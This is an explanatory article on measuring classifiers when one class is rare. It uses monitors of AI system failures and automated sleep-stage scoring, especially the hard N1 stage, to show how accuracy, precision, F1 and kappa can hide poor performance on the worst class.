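# Measuring rare and severe failures: class-balanced sampling and worst-class reporting

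## Why overall accuracy hides rare failures

A classifier is a program or rule that sorts cases into categories, or classes, such as spam and legitimate email, healthy and diseased scans, or safe and harmful outputs from an AI system. The prevalence of a class is its share of all cases, and class imbalance is a large difference in prevalence between classes. Imbalance occurs in medicine, fraud detection and network security, where the rare class is usually the one people are looking for. It also occurs in the safety testing of AI systems, where a severe failure (one harmful enough to matter even when it is very rare) may turn up once in thousands of outputs, or far less often. Researchers handle imbalance in several ways: they score each class separately and look at the worst, train on samples in which every class appears equally often, combine models trained on different samples, and build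 test sets with extra rare cases. Anyone can check what these methods do using published counts from automated sleep scoring, which sorts stretches of a night's recording into sleep stages.

If 100 of 100,000 records of an AI system's behaviour are severe failures, a classifier that labels every record safe finds none of them. Its accuracy, the share of all records it labels correctly, is still 99.9%. This score depends only on the prevalence of failures, because the classifier ignores what the records contain. If failures were ten times rarer, the same classifier would score 99.99%.

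### The confusion matrix and its measures

To see what went wrong, split the total by true class. A confusion matrix is a table that counts, for each true class, how many cases the classifier assigned to each class. With two classes it has four cells. By convention the class of interest, here the severe failures, is "positive". Suppose a second classifier, a detector, catches 90% of the severe failures and wrongly flags 1% of the safe records:

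| | Flagged as failure | Labelled safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe failures | 90 (true positives, TP) | 10 (false negatives, FN) | 100 |
| Safe records | 999 (false positives, FP) | 98,901 (true negatives, TN) | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of a class's members that the classifier correctly identifies. It is called sensitivity in medicine and the true positive rate in other fields. The false positive rate is the share of cases outside the class that the classifier wrongly assigns to it. Precision is the share of cases assigned to the class that actually belong to it. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either of them is low.

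| Measure | Formula | Always-safe rule | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0 | 0.900 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0 | 0.010 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | undefined | 0.083 |
| F1 score | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0 | 0.151 |

The always-safe rule has higher accuracy than the detector, even though it is useless. Its precision is undefined, because it flags nothing and the formula divides zero by zero. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, give an example of the same reversal with 10,000 cases, 100 of them positive. Their always-negative rule has an accuracy of 0.990, against 0.949 for a screening model that finds 80 of the 100 positives. Equal accuracies can also hide a large difference in how many positives are found. In an example by Velarde, Weichert and colleagues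 (2025), in *Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification*, two classifiers both have an accuracy of 0.90 on 1,000 cases with 100 positives, although one finds half of the positives and the other finds none.

The reason is visible once accuracy is written in terms of prevalence p, recall R and false positive rate F:

accuracy = pR + (1 − p)(1 − F)

Overall accuracy is the average of the two classes' success rates, weighted by how common each class is. When 0.1% of records are failures, going from catching none of them to catching all of them raises accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. Wrongly flagging 1% of the safe records lowers accuracy by about ten times as much.

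This also affects what a classifier learns when it is trained to maximize accuracy. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué, 2026) starts from the rule with the lowest possible overall error, which assigns a case to the rare class only when the evidence for that class outweighs the imbalance. Here safe records outnumber failures by 999 to 1, so the rule flags a record only if its features are at least 999 times as likely in a failure as in a safe record. If no record meets that threshold, the most accurate possible classifier labels everything safe.

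### Precision depends on prevalence

Recall looks only at failures and the false positive rate only at safe records. Neither changes when the mix of the two changes, so long as the cases within each class stay the same in kind. Precision combines both classes and does change. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, derive the dependence from Bayes' theorem:

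precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

The numerator is the share of all records that are failures and get flagged. The denominator adds the share that are safe but get flagged, which gives the flagged share of all records. For the detector, pR is 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009 and (1 − p)F is 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.00999. Precision is therefore 0.0009 / 0.01089, or about 0.083, which means about eleven false alarms for every failure caught.

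This detector can still be useful to a reviewer, who would find 90 of the 100 failures by reading the 1,089 flagged records instead of all 100,000. It would be less suitable for a system that automatically shuts down a service at every flag, because 999 of the flags are false alarms.

With R and F held fixed, the same detector looks like this at other prevalences:

| Prevalence of failures | Accuracy | Precision | F1 score |
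|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.945 | 0.989 | 0.942 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.981 | 0.909 | 0.905 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.989 | 0.476 | 0.623 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.990 | 0.083 | 0.151 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.990 | 0.009 | 0.018 |

As failures become rarer, accuracy rises while precision falls sharply. Better recall then hardly helps. When 1 case in 1,000 is a failure, perfect recall would raise precision only from 0.083 to 0.091, whereas halving the false positive rate would raise it to 0.153. Stefan Axelsson (1999) made this argument about intrusion detection, the search for attacks in computer traffic. He concluded that false alarms limit how well such systems can perform, and that under reasonable assumptions a useful one needs a false positive rate of around 1 in 100,000, which he thought might be unattainable.

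The table also shows how a detector can do very well in a test but poorly in use. On a test set that is half failures, this detector would have a precision of 0.989. *Species-specific microRNA discovery and target prediction in the soybean cyst nematode* provides a real example from genomics. It examines classifiers that pick out the precursors of small regulatory RNA molecules from look-alike stretches of the genome. The study estimates that there are about 1,000 look-alikes for each true precursor and recalculates precision at that ratio. At one threshold, a classifier had a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.004. A stricter threshold cut recall to 0.743 and raised precision only to 0.024. According to the study, many others in the field report results from balanced test sets without any such correction.

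Brabec, Komárek and colleagues recommend a simple correction, which is to estimate R and F on whatever test set measures them best and then put the real-world prevalence into the formula. They also show that prevalence can change which of two classifiers has the higher F1 score. On a half-and-half test set, the detector above has an F1 score of 0.94, while a more cautious one with a recall of 0.5 and a false positive rate of 0.001 scores 0.67. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the cautious detector scores higher, at 0.40 to 0.15. People can therefore tell little about how a classifier will perform elsewhere from an F1 score or precision reported without its prevalence.

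### Rarity and severity

Accuracy also doesn't account for how severe a failure is. Like any measure that gives every case equal weight, it weights each class by its frequency, regardless of the harm involved. In the example, a missed severe failure lowers accuracy by one part in 100,000, the same as a false alarm that wastes a minute of a reviewer's time.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) make accuracy's hidden assumption precise in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. They weight each false positive by c and each false negative by 1 − c, then average the weighted errors over all cases. Accuracy equals 1 minus twice this average when c = ½. Ranking classifiers by accuracy is therefore right if the two kinds of error are equally bad, and in general only then. They note that in criminal sentencing, this would treat wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release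 as equally bad.

The ranking in the example flips if a missed failure is bad enough compared with a false alarm. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed failure does k units. The always-safe rule misses 100 failures, for a total harm of 100k. The detector misses 10 and raises 999 false alarms, for a total of 10k + 999. The detector is the better choice once k exceeds about 11. For a severe failure, k is presumably far above that, but someone has to judge how bad each error is, because k can't be estimated from any number of records.

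Rarity is also not a measure of harm. A formatting glitch that occurs once in 100,000 outputs is rare but trivial, and a common failure can be severe. Flores and colleagues see no principled reason to infer an outcome's severity from its prevalence, and they observe that rare outcomes are often the more severe ones. Correcting for rarity therefore does not account for severity. Balanced accuracy, for example, averages the recalls of all classes, so it weights classes equally instead of by prevalence, and equal weights may not match the harms either.

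The F1 score has the same gap. In one simulation, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer varied the threshold at which a classifier flags a case and counted each miss as equal to 20 false alarms. They chose each threshold on one set of 2,000 cases and applied it to another, both with a prevalence of 10%. Among the five thresholds they compared, the one chosen to maximise F1 had the highest F1 score on the test cases, 0.738, but also the highest weighted error, equivalent to 473.5 false alarms per 1,000 cases. A threshold chosen to keep recall at 0.95 or more had the lowest weighted error, 274.0, and the lowest F1 score. The data are artificial, so Baygin and colleagues show that ranking thresholds by F1 and by weighted error can give opposite orders, but they make no claim about how often this happens.

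### Accuracy in published work

In 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of his experimental tornado forecasts and claimed a success rate above 97%. A critic credited him with 23%. Allan Murphy has written a history of the argument that followed. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* shows that correct predictions of no tornado far outnumbered all other outcomes.

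More than a century later, using accuracy to measure performance on imbalanced data was still common, even among specialists. Brabec and Machlica reported in *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) that 201 of 517 surveyed papers on imbalanced problems, about 39%, used accuracy as a measure. The 517 papers came from *Learning from class-imbalanced data* (2017), a review by Guo, Li and colleagues of a decade's work on rare events, so the figure describes practice up to about 2016. Many of the 201 papers may also have reported other measures, but the researchers knew that their data were imbalanced. Brabec and Machlica expected worse practice among researchers who did not know this, and had come across several papers whose proposed method was less accurate than always picking the common class.

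Later counts still find many papers that report accuracy, but they cover different literatures and so cannot show a trend. Flores and colleagues had a language model read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and checked only a handful by hand. Among papers with two-class classifiers, whether or not the classes were imbalanced, 55.8% reported accuracy at the International Conference on Machine Learning and 33.6% did at a conference on health and machine learning. Closer to the present problem, *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026) found that 42 of 68 studies of railway fault detection reported accuracy, and 2 took the costs of errors into account in their evaluation. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) looked at 29 papers that tested generative AI on screening literature for systematic reviews, where relevant articles are usually scarce, and found that 17 reported accuracy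 and 4 reported balanced accuracy.

### Recognising failures and counting them

People use the same vocabulary for two tasks and easily confuse them. The first is recognising a rare class, where the question is how well a classifier sorts cases. The second is estimating the prevalence p, which is how often a system fails. If testers use a classifier to count failures in the records, its mistakes are measurement error in the estimate of p.

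A good recogniser can be a poor counter. The detector flags 1,089 of the 100,000 records, so a tester who took the flagged share for the failure rate would report 1.09% when the truth is 0.1%. If the system never failed at all, the detector would still flag 1% of its records. Solving the denominator of the precision formula for p gives a correction:

p = (flagged share − F) / (R − F)

With the exact values of R and F, the formula returns the correct value, 0.001. But testers can only estimate F from a finite test. If they estimate F as 0.009 when it is actually 0.010, the formula returns 0.0021, about twice the true value. If they estimate F as 0.011, the result is negative.

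A classifier can also flag the right number of cases even when many of its flags are wrong. In the example by Velarde and colleagues, the better of the two classifiers misses 50 of the 100 positives and raises 50 false alarms. It therefore flags exactly as many cases as there are positives, but half of its flags are wrong.

Both recognition and estimation tasks appear below. Sleep scoring is a recognition task, and so is monitoring an AI system in use, where the monitor has to catch each failure as it happens. A claim that a system fails less than once in a million uses is an estimate.

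## Sleep scoring and the worst-scored stage

Sleep scoring means dividing a night's sleep into stages. A sleep laboratory records a person's brain activity (the electroencephalogram, or EEG), eye movements and muscle tone overnight, and cuts the recording into 30-second segments called epochs. A scorer assigns each segment to one of five stages: wake, REM (rapid eye movement) sleep, or one of the non-REM stages N1, N2 and N3, which run from lightest to deepest. Scoring the roughly 1,000 segments in a night by hand is slow and takes specialised training, so researchers have built many classifiers to do it.

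N1 is largely a transition between waking and deeper sleep, and it takes up little of the night. In the first data set discussed below, human scorers labelled 17,578 of 37,022 segments as N2 (47%) and only 2,762 as N1 (7%). A classifier that missed every N1 segment but labelled all the others correctly would have an accuracy of 92.5%.

### Twenty networks trained on balanced samples

Tsinalis, Matthews and Guo (2015), in *Automatic Sleep Stage Scoring Using Time-Frequency Analysis and Stacked Sparse Autoencoders*, set out to raise the score of the worst stage. They used 39 public recordings of 20 healthy adults aged 25 to 34, two from each person except one, who had a single recording. One of six experts had scored each recording. They kept only the time in bed and dropped 61 segments marked as movement. They used a single EEG channel because they wanted a method that could run on a wearable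 device at home.

For each segment they computed 557 features, most of which describe how strong the brain waves are at particular frequencies and how those strengths vary together. They chose the frequencies based on the criteria human scorers follow. They also gave the classifier the features of the two segments on either side, because some scoring rules depend on what comes before or after a segment.

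The classifier was an ensemble of 20 small neural networks called stacked sparse autoencoders, which first learn to reconstruct unlabelled data and then learn the labels. The researchers trained each network on its own class-balanced sample, drawing from every recording as many segments of each stage as there were of N1. Each sample therefore included only about a sixth of the N2 segments, but the 20 samples together covered more of them. To score a new segment, the researchers averaged the 20 networks' probabilities for each stage and picked the stage with the highest average.

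Tsinalis and colleagues tested the method in 20 rounds, each time leaving one person out of training and scoring that person's recordings. They also ran a second test that mixed segments from the same people into the training and test sets, only to compare their method with an earlier study that had done this. In the second test, recall for N1 rose from 60% to 65% and overall accuracy from 78% to 82%. These higher scores don't show how well the method would work in real use, where a classifier has to score people it has never seen. Tsinalis and colleagues called the practice flawed and didn't count the scores as evidence of how good their method was.

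### The mean and the worst stage

Tsinalis and colleagues reported each measure twice, once averaged over the five stages and once for the most misclassified stage, which was always N1. A mean can't show how evenly a classifier performs across stages. A classifier with 78% recall on every stage has the same mean recall as one with 82.5% on four stages and 60% on the fifth.

It was also unclear in advance which stage a user would need. According to the study, REM and N3 matter most for telling normal sleep from sleep in depression, while N1 and N2 matter for the sudden sleep attacks of Parkinson's disease. Common measures of sleep quality depend on detecting wake. The default was to treat all five stages as equally important, but a researcher who cares more about one can multiply its probability by a fixed weight before the classifier picks a stage.

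These are the reported scores, in percent, with 95% bootstrap intervals in brackets. To compute the intervals, the researchers drew 39 recordings at random with replacement and recalculated the scores, repeating this 1,000 times.

| Measure | Mean over five stages | Worst stage (N1) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 93 (92–94) | 88 (86–90) |
| Recall | 78 (75–80) | 60 (55–65) |
| F1 score | 84 (82–86) | 71 (68–75) |
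| Accuracy for one stage against the rest | 86 (84–88) | 76 (74–78) |

Overall accuracy was 78% (75–80). The interval for N1 recall is ten points wide, twice as wide as the interval for the mean. Tsinalis and colleagues calculated all of these scores after rescaling the confusion matrix to give each stage equal weight. This rescaling greatly affects precision and F1. On the actual counts, the F1 score for N1 would be about 47%.

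### What the 2015 comparison leaves open

The 60% recall for N1 looks like a large gain. Earlier studies that also tested on independent data had N1 recall between 19% and 36%, so this is 24 points above the best of them. Mean recall was only one point above the best earlier result, and nearly all of the improvement was in N1, the worst-scored stage.

The study has no run without balancing, so it doesn't show how much the balanced samples contributed to the 24-point difference. The earlier studies also used different electrodes, features and types of classifier. They mostly used recordings of different people, although one of their tests included eight people from an earlier version of the same database. Any of these differences could have contributed to the 24 points.

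Tsinalis and colleagues removed only the information from neighbouring segments, and recall for N1 fell from 60% to 53%. This suggests that context contributed about seven percentage points. They did not separate the contributions of the features, the ensemble and the balancing.

The error rates offer indirect evidence that the balancing worked. A classifier biased towards common stages should mistake N1 for N2 much more often than N2 for N1, but the networks scored 9% of N1 segments as N2 and 7% of N2 segments as N1. The rates for N1 and REM were also close, at 13% and 12%. This is what one would expect if balancing had removed the bias, though nobody knows how lopsided the same networks' errors would have been on unbalanced data.

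### One network with balanced batches

A year later, the group balanced the stages differently in *Automatic Sleep Stage Scoring with Single-Channel EEG Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Tsinalis, Matthews and colleagues, 2016). They used a single convolutional network, a type of neural network that learns its own filters from the raw signal. Training 20 of these would have taken too long, so they balanced the batches instead, using a fresh set of segments with equal numbers from each stage at every training step. They used the same 39 recordings and again tested on people left out of training.

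Recall for N1 was again 60% (53–66). The network correctly classified 1,657 of the 2,762 N1 segments, compared with 1,654 for the ensemble. Its F1 score for N1, rescaled in the same way, was 70% (66–75). Recall was generally lower for the other stages, falling from 81% to 70% for wake and from 80% to 74% for REM, although it rose slightly for N3. Overall accuracy was 74% (71–76) and the mean F1 score was 81% (79–83). Most of the intervals overlap with those from 2015, so it is unclear whether the ensemble is better than the single network.

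In the 2016 paper, Tsinalis and colleagues also trained a second version of the network that differed only in its first layer, where they fixed the filters to the frequencies they had chosen by hand in 2015. Its recall for N1 was 52% (48–56), eight points lower than the first version's. The intervals again overlap a little, but it seems that two classifiers with the same balancing can differ noticeably on the rare class because of how they represent the signal.

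### Rarity is not the whole cause

Scarcity was not the main problem, because wake was nearly as rare as N1 but much easier to recognise. The table gives the counts and recalls from 2015 and a simplified version of the criteria the human scorers used.

| Stage | What scorers look for | Segments | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake | Alpha waves (8–13 Hz) for over half the segment, or weak mixed waves (2–7 Hz) | 3,380 | 81% |
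| N1 | Weak mixed waves (2–7 Hz), with alpha waves for less than half the segment | 2,762 | 60% |
| N2 | Short, distinctive bursts called sleep spindles and K-complexes | 17,578 | 78% |
| N3 | Large slow waves (below 2 Hz) for at least a fifth of the segment | 5,591 | 89% |
| REM | Weak mixed waves (2–7 Hz), rapid eye movements, relaxed chin muscles | 7,711 | 80% |

Wake had only about 600 more segments than N1, yet its recall was 21 points higher. N3 had less than a third as many segments as N2 but the highest recall of any stage. Each network had also trained on equal numbers of every stage, so N1 had the lowest recall even though it was no longer rare in the training sample.

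The scoring criteria explain much of this. N3 has large slow waves and N2 has bursts, but N1 has no waveform of its own. Its weak mixed waves also occur in wake and REM. Scorers separate it from wake partly by whether alpha waves fill more than half of the segment. They rely on eye movements and muscle tone to separate it from REM, but a single EEG channel picks these up poorly. Accordingly, 17% of the N1 segments in the 2015 study were mislabeled as wake and 13% as REM, but almost none as N3.

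Adding the neighbouring segments reduced confusion between N1 and N2 and between N1 and REM, the pairs for which the scoring manual has rules about neighbouring segments. For example, the share of REM segments mistaken for N1 fell from 18% to 12%. The list of rules that Tsinalis and colleagues drew up from the manual has none of this kind for N1 and wake, and the confusion between those two stages hardly changed.

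Extra signals also improve N1 scoring. Hoseini, Baseri and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Scorer Modeling*, trained random forests (ensembles of decision trees) with and without a measure of chin muscle tone. Adding muscle tone raised the F1 score for N1 from 24% to 34% on recordings of 25 healthy volunteers, using the labels supplied with the data. The score rose from 7% to 14% on recordings of 55 patients with sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing. Both runs had the same number of N1 segments, so the improvement can't have come from making N1 less rare.

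### Human scorers disagree most about N1

A classifier learns N1 from human labels, and human scorers often disagree about N1. Hoseini and colleagues used the Dreem Open Datasets, DOD-H (healthy volunteers) and DOD-O (patients). Five experienced technicians scored every recording, and all five gave the same label to 59% of the segments in DOD-H and 57% in DOD-O. Among segments whose final label was N1, all five agreed on only 12% in each data set, compared with 67% in DOD-H and 72% in DOD-O for wake.

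Strøm, Skjærbæk and colleagues (2026), in *Fully-automated sleep staging*, asked a second scorer to score 31 recordings without seeing the first scorer's labels. The recordings came from a study of Parkinson's disease and of a REM sleep disorder that often precedes it. They chose 21 recordings because the first scorer and their classifier agreed poorly, and the other ten from recordings with better agreement. The F1 score for N1 between the two people was 0.47 in the first group and 0.49 in the second. Surprisingly, they agreed on N1 about as poorly in the ten easier recordings, but the sample is small and was chosen to be difficult, so these scores don't describe scorers in general.

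The F1 score between two human scorers is the same whichever one is treated as correct, because swapping them only swaps precision and recall. So a classifier that copied one of these scorers perfectly would get an F1 score of 0.47 to 0.49 for N1 when tested against the other. Low N1 scores are therefore partly due to disagreement in the labels. Strøm and colleagues conclude that variable human scoring limits performance, and they would suspect overfitting if a model clearly exceeded the agreement between human scorers.

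A consensus of several scorers allows higher scores. Dei Rossi, Metaldi and colleagues (2025), in *SLEEPYLAND*, compared individual scorers and an ensemble of neural networks, called SOMNUS, with the consensus of the five technicians. The F1 scores for N1 were as follows:

| | DOD-H (healthy) | DOD-O (sleep apnoea) |
|---|---|---|
| Five human scorers, average | 50.3% | 44.9% |
| Best human scorer on N1 | 55.2% | 48.5% |
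| SOMNUS | 60.9% | 55.3% |

SOMNUS had never trained on either data set, so overfitting to these technicians can't explain its lead. Dei Rossi and colleagues think that a model trained on recordings from many laboratories, with many scoring styles, gets closer to what scorers have in common than any single scorer does. The difference from the human scorers on N1 was statistically significant in DOD-O but not in the smaller DOD-H.

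Measured against a single scorer, a second person would achieve an F1 score of around 0.5 for N1, and a good ensemble measured against a consensus of five scorers gets to around 0.55 or 0.6. Neither figure is a hard limit, because a model trained on one person's labels can learn that person's habits and score higher against them, and some groups of sleepers may be easier to score. But a target of 0.9 would make little sense while trained people disagree this much about which segments are N1. Better labels or a clearer definition of the stage might help more than further class balancing.

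A single expert scored each recording in the Tsinalis studies, and one of these experts scored 27 of the 39. The 2015 study found mean F1 scores between 83% and 84% both for that expert's recordings and for the rest. This is mildly reassuring about the classifier as a whole, but the comparison averages over all five stages, so it doesn't show whether the scores for N1 were also similar.

### N1 in studies from 2025 and 2026

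N1 is still hard to score, even with more data and larger models. Dei Rossi and colleagues trained three types of neural network on up to 27,494 recordings, combined them in SOMNUS, and tested the combination on 24 data sets. The mean F1 score for N1 was 48.9% over the 17 data sets that had contributed to training and 46.4% over the seven that had not. The mean for REM was about 89% in both groups.

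N1 scores vary widely between data sets: 64.9% in a group of adolescents aged about 18, but 31.2% in a sleep-clinic data set that Dei Rossi and colleagues single out as difficult because it includes people with narcolepsy. Both figures are averages of scores for individual recordings, calculated from actual counts, so they aren't comparable with the 71% from 2015, which was calculated from a rescaled matrix.

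N3 was the worst-scored stage in two of the 24 data sets. It scored 36.1% against 50.6% for N1 in APPLES, and 48.6% against 50.0% in WSC. Someone who tracked only N1, assuming it was the hardest stage, would have missed the weakest result in both, so the worst class has to be identified again in each new population.

Strøm and colleagues took U-Sleep, an existing network trained on 19,236 recordings, and trained it further on 339 recordings from their two research centres. The F1 score for N1 rose from 0.39 to 0.52 on recordings held out from the extra training. N1 was less scarce here, at about 16% of sleep, but it still had the lowest score of the five stages. The model's average confidence was also lowest for N1, at 0.58, compared with 0.83 for wake.

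*SleepEffFormer* (Paul, Shovo and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the experiment missing from the 2015 paper. Its network is small and uses one EEG channel from the same database. To handle class imbalance, the researchers weighted the training error on each segment in inverse proportion to how common its sleep stage was, so a mistake on an N1 segment counted about nine times as much as one on an N2 segment. This weighted loss has a similar purpose to balanced sampling but keeps all of the data.

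The F1 score for N1 was 0.391 with the weighted loss and below 0.30 without it. Removing the weighting also lowered the mean F1 score over all five stages from 0.789 to 0.742. That is a total fall of 0.235 across the stages, so either N1 fell far below 0.30 or some other stages' scores fell too. Paul and colleagues write that recall fell most for N1.

This is some evidence that correcting for imbalance helps the rare stage, because the comparison changes nothing else about the model. But the test set had only 11 recordings, and Paul and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals. Even with weighting, the network mistook 32% of N1 segments for N2 and 15% for wake, so it recognised at most 53% of them.

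Hoseini and colleagues show how easily overall accuracy can hide this. They mainly aimed to derive better labels from the five technicians' scores by weighting each technician differently for each stage. They compared the new labels with the data sets' own labels in 12 settings: three types of classifier, with and without muscle tone, on both data sets. In all 12, overall accuracy was higher with the new labels and the F1 score for N1 was lower. Perhaps the new labels assign fewer doubtful segments to N1, which would make the labels easier to predict overall and N1 harder to find.

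The random forest with muscle tone had an accuracy of 86% on DOD-O with the new labels, but its F1 score for N1 was 6.5%. A support vector machine had an accuracy of 79% and an F1 score for N1 of zero. Hoseini and colleagues used mostly default settings and left correcting for class imbalance to future work. They point out the low N1 scores and argue against hiding them.

### Which metrics to read

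The American Academy of Sleep Medicine publishes the scoring manual that most laboratories follow. Rongo, Ryals and colleagues, who are members of the academy's artificial intelligence committee, have written a short guide to help clinicians judge sleep-scoring products. Their firmest advice is never to interpret accuracy alone, because a common class such as N2 can inflate it.

The committee members recommend starting from the errors that would do most harm. If a missed case is dangerous, recall comes first, and the clinician has to accept more false alarms. They consider the F1 score a useful secondary measure, but warn that it can hide poor recall in rare conditions. For imbalanced data they also suggest the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four cells of the confusion matrix, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds.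 They prefer the latter to the more familiar area under the ROC curve (recall against false positive rate), which can look high even when a model misses important cases.

For comparing a model with human scorers, Rongo and colleagues point to Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is zero for a classifier that gives every segment the same label. Labelling every segment in the 2015 recordings N2 would match the experts on 47% of them, but chance agreement would also be 47%. Kappa is much less sensitive to poor performance on a single stage. SOMNUS had an average kappa of 0.85 against the consensus on DOD-O, a very good result, but its F1 score for N1 was 55%. The guide recommends reading kappa alongside other metrics, and for a rare stage the useful ones are that stage's own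 recall and precision.

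## How the choice of measure changes the result

The 2015 sleep-scoring networks correctly labelled 60% of N1 segments. Their precision for N1, meaning how often an N1 label was right, is 39%, 65% or 88% for the same outputs, depending on how one counts. Tsinalis and colleagues published all the counts, so anyone can check this. The rows below are the expert's labels and the columns are the networks'.

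| Expert's label | Wake | N1 | N2 | N3 | REM | Total | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake | 2,744 | 441 | 34 | 23 | 138 | 3,380 | 81.2% |
| N1 | 472 | 1,654 | 262 | 8 | 366 | 2,762 | 59.9% |
| N2 | 621 | 1,270 | 13,696 | 1,231 | 760 | 17,578 | 77.9% |
| N3 | 143 | 7 | 469 | 4,966 | 6 | 5,591 | 88.8% |
| REM | 308 | 899 | 340 | 0 | 6,164 | 7,711 | 79.9% |
| Total | 4,288 | 4,271 | 14,801 | 6,228 | 7,434 | 37,022 | |
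| Precision | 64.0% | 38.7% | 92.5% | 79.7% | 82.9% | | |

Of the 37,022 segments, 29,224 are scored correctly (the diagonal), so overall accuracy is 78.9%. Balanced accuracy, the unweighted average of the five recalls, is 77.5%. The two are close only because N2, which makes up almost half of the segments, happens to have a recall near the average. The worst-class recall is 59.9%, for N1.

The stages rank differently by precision than by recall. N2 has the second-lowest recall but the highest precision, while wake has the second-highest recall and the second-lowest precision. N1 is lowest on both measures. The networks labelled 4,271 segments N1, about 55% more than the expert did.

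### Three values for the precision of N1

On the raw counts, 1,654 of the 4,271 segments labelled N1 were N1, which gives 38.7%.

For the second value, suppose all five stages were equally common. The networks labelled 13.0% of wake segments, 7.2% of N2, 0.1% of N3 and 11.7% of REM as N1. With 100 segments of each stage, they would label about 60 N1 segments and 32 others as N1, so precision would be 60 / 92, or 65%.

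The third value gives equal weight to N1 and to the average of the other four stages, whose error rates average 8.0%. With 100 segments on each side, the networks would label 60 segments as N1 correctly and 8 wrongly, so precision would be 60 / 68, or 88%.

| Weighting of the stages | Share of N1 | Recall | Precision | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 7.5% | 60% | 39% | 47% |
| Five equally common stages | 20% | 60% | 65% | 62% |
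| N1 against the average of the rest | 50% | 60% | 88% | 71% |

Tsinalis and colleagues reported 88% and 71%. They describe in words how they gave each stage equal weight, then treated one stage at a time as positive and the other four combined as negative. Taken literally, this description gives 65%, so the third reading is a reconstruction. It does reproduce all nine of their published scores after rounding, including the means over the five stages. Their overall accuracy of 78% is also closer to the balanced value of 77.5% than to the raw 78.9%.

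In *DeepSleepNet*, Supratak, Dong and colleagues (2017) recomputed the scores from the same raw counts. They got an F1 score of 47.0% for N1, compared with 71% in the original paper, and a mean of 73.7% over the five stages, compared with 84%. The same recalculation for the single network of 2016 lowered its F1 score for N1 from 70% to 43.7%. Yike Guo is an author of all three papers, so the lower scores did not come from a rival group.

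Tsinalis and colleagues rescaled their results because, they argue, raw counts weight each stage by how common it is, which makes little sense in sleep medicine. They also rescaled the results of the earlier studies, so the same rule applied to every study in the comparison. This is a fair way to compare classifiers tested on people who sleep differently. But of the 4,271 segments in these recordings that the classifier labelled N1, 61% are not N1.

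### The same rates with a rarer class

The three values come from nearly the same recall and false positive rate, but at prevalences of 7.5%, 20% and 50%. Prevalence can be much lower. Suppose 1 record in 1,000 was a severe failure, and a monitor had the rates from the third reading, a recall of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.08. Among 100,000 records, it would catch 60 of the 100 failures and wrongly flag 7,992 of the 99,900 safe records. Its precision would be 60 / 8,052, or about 0.7%.

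A paper that rescaled the classes to equal weight could report a precision of 88% for this monitor, but a reviewer reading the monitor's flags would find 133 false alarms for every real failure. To raise precision to 50% at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from 8% to 0.06%.

Balanced measures therefore describe the classifier but not the alarms a user will see, which also depend on the real prevalence.

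### Macro-F1, the geometric mean and kappa

Researchers usually want one number for all classes, and several measures provide it. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the classes' F1 scores. The geometric mean is the kth root of the product of all k classes' recalls. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so it needs an estimate of chance agreement. Multiplying the expert's share of each stage in the matrix by the networks' share of that stage, then adding the five products, gives an estimate of 27.6%. Kappa is therefore (0.789 − 0.276) / (1 − 0.276), or 0.71.

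Deliberately breaking the classifier shows what these measures respond to. Suppose a programmer changed every N1 output of the 2015 networks to N2, so that they never reported N1. The middle column below shows the resulting scores. The last column gives the scores of DeepSleepNet, a later network that Supratak and colleagues also tested on people left out of training, using the same EEG channel and database.

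| Measure | 2015 networks | Same, with N1 changed to N2 | DeepSleepNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 78.9% | 77.9% | 82.0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Macro-F1 | 73.7% | 63.7% | 76.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 77.5% | 67.0% | 78.7% |
| Geometric mean of recalls | 76.9% | 0 | 77.0% |
| N1 recall | 59.9% | 0 | 50.1% |
| N1 precision | 38.7% | undefined | 43.5% |
| N1 F1 score | 47.0% | 0 | 46.6% |

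Losing the whole N1 stage lowers accuracy by only one percentage point and kappa by 0.04. The drops are small because the change also corrects 1,270 N2 segments that the networks had mistaken for N1, which offsets most of the 1,654 N1 segments it newly misclassifies. Macro-F1 and balanced accuracy each drop noticeably, by about ten points, but a reader who saw only the new value would assume the classifier was mediocre and wouldn't guess that it missed a stage entirely. Only the geometric mean and the scores for N1 fall to zero.

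Macro-F1 reflects both precision and recall in every class. Because it includes precision, it also changes with prevalence. The mean F1 scores of 84% and 73.7% above are both macro-F1 scores, computed from differently weighted counts. The geometric mean of the recalls is insensitive to prevalence and falls to zero if any recall does, so it is useful for detecting a class that the classifier never identifies correctly. However, it ignores precision, and as long as no recall is close to zero, it behaves much like balanced accuracy, so strong classes can make up for a weak one. The 2015 networks and DeepSleepNet have almost the same geometric mean, 76.9% and 77.0%, although their recalls for N1 differ by ten points.

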